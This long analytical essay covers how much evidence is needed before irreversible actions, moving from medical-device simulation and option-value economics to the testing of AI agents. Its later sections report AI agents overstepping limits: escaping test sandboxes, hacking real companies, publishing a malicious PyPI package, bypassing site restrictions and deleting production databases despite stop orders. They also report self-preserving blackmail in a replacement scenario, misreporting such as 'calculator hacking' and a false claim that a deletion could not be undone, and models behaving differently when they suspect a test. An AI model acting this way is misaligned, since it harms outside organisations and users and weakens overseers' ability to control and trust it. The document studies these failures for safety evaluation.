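- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer would do, taking into account both its severity and its probability.

The consequence of a wrong answer doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so even a manufacturer that trusts its simulator completely has to consider what an error would do to the patient.

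The higher the model risk, the more rigorous the checks should be. V&V 40 lists 23 credibility factors, and for each one the manufacturer chooses a level of rigour to match the risk. For example, the levels for the number of physical samples used in validation are one sample, several samples, and enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Before doing the work, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends discussing the plan with its staff at this stage. Afterwards, the manufacturer has to explain why the actual results are enough, and it may still argue that the model is adequate even if it missed some of its goals.

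ASME describes V&V 40 as a framework for engineering judgement, not a quantitative method. In a 2024 FDA webinar on the guidance, somebody asked whether a manufacturer could seek approval for a device in the highest risk class on simulation alone. Finn Donaldson, an FDA team leader, answered "in theory, absolutely", but expected it to be very difficult because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He thought a mix of clinical and simulated data would be easier to defend.

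The FDA has since proposed a similar approach for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the January 2025 draft also rates a model by its influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

### One model in two roles

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to the titanium plates that surgeons use to hold broken ribs together. They simulated a standard test in which rollers bend the plate, and considered two uses of the model. In one, a manufacturer adds screw holes to a plate and relies on the simulation alone to show that the plate performs as well as before. In the other, the manufacturer introduces pre-curved plates, and the simulation supports physical tests of the new shapes.

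A failed plate could require another operation, so Park and Lee rated the consequence as medium in both cases. They rated the model's influence as high in the first case and medium in the second. They applied the stricter set of checks to both, and varied only how closely the model had to match the measurements. In the second case, where the model had a supporting role, they accepted errors of up to 10%.

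The model matched physical bending tests to within 5%, and it predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, which is much smaller than the model's known error. The prediction can still be right if the model's percentage error is almost the same for both designs, because the errors then cancel in the comparison. But Park and Lee did not bend any real plates with extra holes, so they could not check this directly, and they acknowledge that such tests would add to the evidence. They also used only one loading arrangement, which earned the lowest grade for the number and range of test conditions. One arrangement may be enough for a question about the standard bending test, but it is weak evidence about how a plate holds up under months of breathing.

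The manufacturer could improve the model or physically test one plate with extra holes. The test would reduce the simulation's influence, and so the credibility it needs. Reducing the influence does not always remove the danger, however. ASME (2026) has published an example in which engineers use a simulation to find the weakest size of a knee implant's tray and then put that size through a fatigue test. The physical test provides the final evidence, but if the simulation picks the wrong size, nobody tests the weakest one.

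### What waiting is worth

V&V 40 helps a manufacturer match its checks to the risk, but it does not show when another check is no longer worth doing. Economists studying land development worked out part of the answer in 1974, in Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

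Their idea is called quasi-option value. It is the value of being able to learn something before making an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that could be cleared for farming. Suppose that clearing it now is worth 200. Leaving it alone is worth 20 in the first year, after which biologists will know whether the forest is worth another 300 or only 40, with equal probability. Clearing it at that point would be worth 120. The options are:

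- Clear it now: 200
- Commit now to keeping it forever: 20 + (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 40) = 190
- Wait a year, then choose: 20 + (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 120) = 230

A planner who compared only the first two would clear the forest. Waiting is better because the planner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it does not. If V is the forest's future value and D is the value of clearing it later,

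quasi-option value = E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], D) = 210 − 170 = 40

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The information is worth 40, but waiting without it would cost 10 compared with clearing the forest now (200 − 190), so the net gain from waiting is 30. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, keeps these two quantities apart, though the OECD uses the term for the net gain.

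Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if nothing will be learned, or if what is learned cannot change the decision. Linda Ham relied on the second condition when she considered the damage to Columbia's wing. Her logic was valid, because images of the damage would have had no value for the decision if nothing could have been done about it, but her premise that nothing could be done was doubtful. If the main doubt is about the simulator itself, waiting for more simulated runs has little value because they would reveal little about that doubt.

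In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states that investors should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

### When another test pays

Suppose an irreversible action would cause a loss of 10,000 if it failed. A further test costs 10 and catches 80% of failures before they happen. The test's expected saving is

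P(failure) × P(test catches the failure) × loss

With a 1% chance of failure, the test saves an expected 0.01 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 80, so it is worth its cost of 10. With a 0.1% chance, it saves only 8 and is not worth it. The test breaks even at a 0.125% chance of failure.

The same calculation shows when to stop testing. If an action with a 1% chance of failure passes the test, that chance drops to about 0.2%. A second, equally good and independent test would save about 16, so it is also worthwhile. After a second pass the chance is about 0.04%, and a third test would save only about 3, so the engineers should act after two passes. If the loss were a hundred times as large, at 1,000,000, they should require five. The bar rises by only three tests because each independent pass cuts the chance of failure to about a fifth.

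This example assumes that cancelling a bad action has no downside and that the test never rejects a good one. If the test rejected 5% of good actions, and each was worth 500, the average loss would be about 25 per action. At a 1% chance of failure, this would reduce the test's net benefit from 70 to about 45.

It also assumes that the test catches 80% of the remaining failures, but earlier tests may already have removed those that are easy to find. A second simulator that shares the first one's wind-tunnel data might catch only 10% of the rest. At a 1% chance of failure, it would then save 10, just enough to break even.

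Finally, nobody knows the chance of failure exactly. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that it is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that their simulator is wrong and the true figure is 5%. The average is then 0.59%, at which the test saves about 47. A test that looks wasteful if the simulator is right may be well worth buying, provided it can catch failures the simulator misses.

### When waiting does the harm

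The forest is still there after a year, but a patient may die while doctors wait for better evidence, and a power outage may spread while engineers test a repair. If the outage causes another 100 in losses during the test, the test costs 110 in all and saves 80, so the engineers should make the repair without testing it first, even though it is irreversible. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that happens during a delay is also irreversible.

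This is a problem for any rule that treats inaction as the safe choice. The precautionary principle is often used that way, although its best-known statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is an argument against waiting. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions like this one. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he objects to stronger versions that forbid any course of action that might do serious harm, because doing nothing can also do serious harm and so these versions forbid every option.

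In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein adds that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time cannot be recovered. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody can have the oil in those years. He thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean one of two things. One is the economists' argument that it is worth paying for flexibility until we know more, which supports spending extra on precautions. The other is that some losses, like the extinction of a species, are different in kind, so money cannot properly measure them. This second meaning does not imply any particular policy, but it does mean that a single figure such as 10,000 may leave out part of what is at stake.

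Sunstein's criticism defeats a blanket rule against acting on weak evidence, but not a comparison of the losses from acting and from waiting. However, people can exaggerate the losses from waiting as easily as the safety of acting, so claims of urgency also need evidence.

Averages can also mislead when one failure would end the enterprise. Suppose a loss of 10,000 would bankrupt a company, and the company takes a hundred actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing such a loss. Testing every action would cost 1,000 and save 800 on average, so by the earlier calculation the company should not test. But testing would cut its chance of bankruptcy from about 10% to 2%, and its owners might reasonably pay the extra 200 for that. A government that could absorb the loss would have less reason to pay it.

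Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the company. If the company would bear only 1,000 of the 10,000 and bystanders the rest, the test is worth 8 to the company even when the chance of failure is 1%, so it would skip a test that saves everyone together 80. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for development that damages the environment: private decision-makers invest more than is best for society. Making the company pay for all the damage would correct this, but only if it had enough money. The FDA's approach also helps, because it defines the consequence by the harm to the patient, not the manufacturer's losses. Caps on public risk, like those for rocket launches, also protect people who have no say in the decision.

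### Changing the action instead of the evidence

If engineers cannot get enough evidence for an action, they may be able to change the action so that it needs less. Suppose an organisation accepts an expected loss of no more than 10. With 10,000 at stake, the chance of failure must be at most 0.1%, and by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 relevant trials without a failure to support that. The requirement falls as the expected loss from a failure falls:

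| Change to the action | Average loss if it fails | Highest acceptable chance of failure | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Start at a tenth of the scale | 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Add a backup that works four times in five | 2,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| Delay the final effects, so that operators can reverse half of the failures | 5,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| All three | 100 | 10% | 30 |

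A smaller first action also lets engineers compare a real result with the simulator's prediction. In 2006, six volunteers at a London hospital received the first human doses of the antibody TGN1412 only minutes apart, and all six became critically ill. Animal tests had not predicted this reaction. If the doctors had treated one volunteer and waited a day, they would probably have spared the other five. Waiting would have had little downside, and the doctors would have learned of the reaction within hours. However, a small trial can miss failures that appear only at full scale, such as a network failure that occurs with a million users but not with a hundred.

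A backup needs its own evidence, although engineers can often test it more easily than the whole system. It also has to fail for different reasons than the primary system does, unlike Ariane 5's backup inertial unit, which failed for the same reason as the primary unit. Multiplying the three reductions in the table assumes that whatever defeats one measure does not also defeat the others.

Delaying an action's irreversible effects lets people act first and learn afterwards. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day before releasing it, and an archive can keep deleted records for a month before erasing them. The delay helps only if somebody looks for problems during that time, can recognise one, and has already checked that the reversal works. It also has to be longer than the failure takes to appear. If corrupted records are usually discovered at the end of the quarter, keeping the originals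 for a month will save few of them.

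## What does a simulated trial reveal about an AI agent's first real action?

Starting small and delaying an action's final effects limit the damage if an AI agent makes a mistake, but they don't show how likely a mistake is. To estimate that, developers rely mostly on simulation. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which its actions should not reach anything real. The agent can refund an order or delete a database there thousands of times without harming anyone. But the sandbox has to imitate the software the agent uses and the people it deals with, and the agent may recognise the imitation and behave differently.

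### Copied software and invented tools

The most faithful method is to give the agent a working copy of the software. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tests from 2024, has a database of orders or flights, tools for changing it, and company rules that the agent must follow. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the correct result, so it can detect when the agent has cancelled the wrong order. But the copy contains only what its builders put in. The agent never has to deal with a bank declining a refund or a colleague editing the same order at the same time.

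Copying every system an agent might use is a lot of work. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which a second language model generates the tools' responses. If the agent asks to transfer money, the second model uses a description of the banking tool to write a plausible reply. This let the researchers test agents with 36 tools in 144 scenarios without building any of the tools. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures found in these tests could also happen in reality. ToolEmu was therefore useful for finding hazards but not for measuring how often they occur, because the simulated bank may accept a payment that a real one would refuse.

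Newer versions give the second model more information. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one that OpenAI uses for coding agents. Its tool simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator had all of it.

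However, a realistic response can be wrong. A simulated message that a file has been saved looks the same whether or not the real system would have saved it.

### Simulated customers are too helpful

In τ-bench and many similar tests, another language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real ones. They had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding at most 77.8% of the time. Its failure rate with people was therefore 36.4%, about 1.6 times the lowest rate with those simulators, 22.2%.

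The transcripts help explain the difference. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number immediately, while a real customer might only say that she needed help with a return. The agent therefore got less practice at working out which order a customer meant, and a mistake there could lead it to cancel the wrong one.

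A better language model does not always imitate customers better. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how people had behaved, it became more lifelike in some ways but less lifelike overall. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users made the agent look worse than real people did, apparently because the models struggled to follow their role instructions.

The scoring also needs validation. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, the human customers judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged a third to be failures or only partial successes. Either judgement can be wrong, because the program cannot recognise a second acceptable solution and a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record.

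Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at how the error varies with the difficulty of the task. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the same tasks with the same agent. The researchers summarised the mismatch as an expected calibration error:

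ECE = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated users|

The sum is over difficulty levels, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator was 60%.

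The six simulated success levels run from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so the simulated average is 50%, while the average with American participants was 45.2%. An evaluator who compared only these averages would think the simulator was nearly right, because its errors at different levels partly cancel. Some of the mismatch on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on a task has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably looked harder in the simulation than they were.

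Results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Changing only the model that played the customer could move the success rate by almost nine points. A simulated trial can therefore predict an agent's first real conversation better for some people than for others.

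### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an earlier model already in use can test a new one without inventing customers. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. They measure how often these responses contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, they measure the same rates in the new model's real conversations and compare the two sets. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an AI model's failure rates before release predict its failure rates afterwards.

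The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Across 60 comparisons from three of the releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They fixed the forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the real rates, and most were within a factor of five.

However, replaying was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. Replaying scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and worse for the other nine. It was more useful when rates changed, giving the better estimate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

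The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. As with robot simulators, a high correlation did not rule out a large error in a particular failure rate. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

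A replay also covers only what people have already asked for. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If a developer gives an agent a new power, such as making payments, no old conversation contains a payment to replay. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a change. The main forecasts concern single responses in ChatGPT, not long tasks in which an agent acts on other systems. Replays provide the strongest evidence when a new model takes over familiar work, where its first real action is closer to a repeat of what earlier models did.

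### An agent may recognise the test

Unlike Dragonfly's lander, an AI model might act more carefully because somebody is grading it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it, and it matters if the model then behaves differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in agent tasks than in ordinary chats.

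Williams and colleagues later made a similar comparison with GPT-5.2, and added two measures of what the model wrote in its reasoning while it worked:

| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
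| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows what a separate copy of the model could tell from the finished transcript when asked, not whether the model was thinking about this as it worked. Every coding test was recognisable, but none led the model to write that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Replays came close to real use on all three measures, so evaluation awareness is partly due to flaws in the tests, which developers can reduce.

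To see what this could do to a measurement, suppose a model treats a share t of its trials as tests. Then

measured failure rate = t × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − t) × (failure rate when it does not)

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested models, including its own Claude Opus 4, as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. When the prompt asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real, the model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If it had concluded that it was being tested in 90% of runs, the measured blackmail rate would have been about 11%. If it then treated every real case of this scenario as real, the true rate would have been nearly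 five times as high.

The scenario was contrived, so the 55.1% figure does not predict how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use. The study took place in 2025, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original tests. But the difference between the two figures is still a problem for any test of what an agent is inclined to do.

### Does suspecting a test change what the model does?

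The comparison in *Agentic Misalignment* does not settle this, because nobody assigned the runs to the two groups at random. The model may have refused to blackmail anyone for another reason and then mentioned the test. Or it may have noticed something odd in the emails that affected both whether it thought it was being tested and how it behaved.

A better experiment changes only a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this by editing models' reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when the researchers removed those passages. In the 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that some interventions to suppress internal signals associated with recognising tests increased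 misbehaviour. Both results suggest that suspicion can make a model behave better in a test than it would in reality.

Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. They were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

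In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as simulated in its reasoning.

In July Anthropic said the incidents happened partly because the models believed their targets were simulated. It has now withdrawn that explanation because it was based on what Claude said about its own beliefs. In one of several tests of the explanation, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about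 1% of its actions.

They also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated site instead. This model's statements about being in a simulation were therefore a poor predictor of its actions.

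The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described a follow-up question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some signs that it represented the environment as real while calling it simulated, but Anthropic considers these results weak because the tools can produce false explanations.

The September assessment also describes a new simulation of a similar task that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run by the newer models, the model correctly reasoned that the environment was fake. An agent that attacks a fake company because it has recognised a simulation may do no harm in the real world. Or it may call a real company fake, as Mythos 5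 did. The simulated rates do not distinguish between these possibilities, and they are probably inflated because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A model may behave better if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct, and worse if it thinks nobody can be hurt. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the test, so evaluators cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

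### A trial is a simulation only if its effects are contained

The four incidents were meant to be simulations, but for the organisations whose systems Claude entered, they were real attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports less severe cases of the same kind. While Anthropic was testing Claude or using it internally, the model:

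- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that, during tests, 20 visa applications were filed on a US government website and a fabricated homicide report was sent to the authorities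 in Philadelphia. Officials had not processed any of the applications when the problem came to light.

Such failures can also happen without a misconfigured sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test with a simulated target. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's tests at the time, but no longer is.

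In each case, the agent took its first real action of that kind before anyone had decided to allow it. An evaluator therefore has to verify that the sandbox is closed before relying on it, and the agent's instructions are not evidence that it is. Searching transcripts for problems afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Its second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that now blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect.

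Containing the agent in a closed environment usually makes the trial less realistic and easier to recognise as a simulation. As a compromise, OpenAI's tool simulator uses read-only access to real services. The agent sees what a real system would return but should be unable to change anything. This access still needs checking, because some web links cancel a subscription or confirm an order as soon as somebody opens them.

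### Failures of ability, instruction and disposition

Simulation measures some causes of harmful actions much better than others. It is best at measuring failures of ability, where the agent tries to do the right thing and cannot. For example, an agent may delete the wrong files because it misread a folder's name. Engineers can copy the folder exactly, run the agent a thousand times and count the errors. It would usually matter little if the agent recognised the test, because it is already trying to succeed, although a model could in principle do badly on purpose. The copy mainly needs to behave like the original in the ways that affect the task.

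In a failure of instruction, the agent can do the task, but the people who set it up left out or misstated something important. None of the instructions in the four cybersecurity incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but the command for doing so did not work. Simulation can reveal such problems only if its instructions are as incomplete as real ones. Test designers tend to write clear instructions, and simulated customers supply details that real customers omit, so these failures are easy to miss. Replaying real requests is a better way to find them.

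A failure of disposition is a tendency to do harm even when the agent could avoid it and has adequate instructions. Simulation measures this least well, because the result may depend on whether the agent thinks the situation is real. Simulation can also reveal the tendency only in situations that somebody thought to test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

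Engineers can sometimes separate instruction from disposition by changing one thing and running the agent again. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 at the point where it was attacking the real company:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which it continued to access the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
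| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but clearer limits did, which suggests that the instructions were mainly at fault. Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder came just before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A trial that checks only the first response to an instruction would miss this decline.

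Good behaviour in a single real case is also weak evidence of a good disposition. In the remaining incident, an internal research model broke into several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. An evaluator who saw only the original run might have overestimated how reliably the model stops when it realises a target is real.

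## What must an AI agent show today before it acts irreversibly?

In most cases, an AI agent's owner doesn't have to show anything before the agent acts irreversibly. A rocket needs a licence before its first launch, but nobody needs one to give an AI agent the password to a live database. The law sets conditions for some high-risk uses, and AI companies have their own rules. Most of these rules are meant to keep a person in control or make the agent's actions reversible, and few require evidence that the agent will act correctly.

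### Agents that deleted real data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also restores the database, and it worked when Lemkin tried it.

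On 24 April 2026 another agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane (lifeof_jer), writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and one command to Railway, which hosted the data. The same command deleted the backups.

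The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. The agent's access token also worked outside the staging environment.

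ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, but that a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, and restoring the data could not give PocketOS's customers that time back.

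In a third case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The same instruction had worked in a trial on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued when she told it to stop. The test inbox was too small to trigger the condensing, so the real one was outside the trial's domain of validation.

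### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* contains the clearest legal condition on reversibility. It lets developers test high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, in real conditions before putting them on the market. A national authority must approve the test plan, although 30 days without an answer counts as approval unless national law rules that out. The test can last up to six months and can be extended by another six.

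The EU AI Act requires that qualified people oversee the test and that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A recruiter can ignore a system's recommendation about which job applicants to interview, but the requirement is harder to apply to an agent that emails the rejections itself. On a strict reading, the developer would have to hold each email until somebody had checked the decision. That would protect the applicants, but the agent would send its first unchecked rejection only after the test had ended.

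Article 60 of the EU AI Act does not require an AI system to perform well in simulation before it is tested in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, but Article 60 sets no conditions for work done inside one.

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems in ordinary use. The people in charge must be able to stop the system and override or reverse its output. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. But Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risk and autonomy, so a regulator could object to a stop button that nobody has time to press.

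Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. It requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This prevents them from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but they still choose it themselves, and they do not have to validate the test environment.

Articles 9 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 60, so that article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments also added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act. It lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in more products, including cars, aircraft and machinery.

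Most agents are not subject to any of these articles. A coding agent or an email assistant does not count as high-risk merely because it can delete things.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. Under the framework, organisations should require human approval at important checkpoints, for example before an agent permanently deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment. The framework also recommends testing an agent in an environment close to the real one and then introducing it gradually. It does not explain how to measure whether the test environment is close enough.

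NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked for comments on the security of AI agents, including how well developers can already undo unwanted actions. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, alongside a project on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Standards for identification and authorisation would help to establish which agent deleted a database and who had given it access, but not whether the agent was ready for that access.

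US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill would let people authorise agents to act for them on large online platforms. Warner's office (2026) gives shopping, personal finance and travel booking as examples. Also on 21 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records in real time and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Their providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove providers that broke the rules. If a recognised body certified an agent, its provider would be presumed to comply unless somebody showed otherwise.

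The bill does not explicitly require testing, but a court could one day read that duty into the prudent-person standard, since a prudent person might well rehearse an irreversible action. The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent acts without authorisation. In July it was pending before the Senate commerce committee. Warner's related Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment.

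### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its standards.

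During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to escape. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use the model with the internet and company systems, and OpenAI examines the alerts from this use before release. The employee stage provides real evidence on a smaller scale, much like a staged driving permit, but some actions at that stage may already be irreversible. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

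These reviews determine whether a model may reach more users, but they don't include a separate decision about each new kind of action, such as an agent's first payment.

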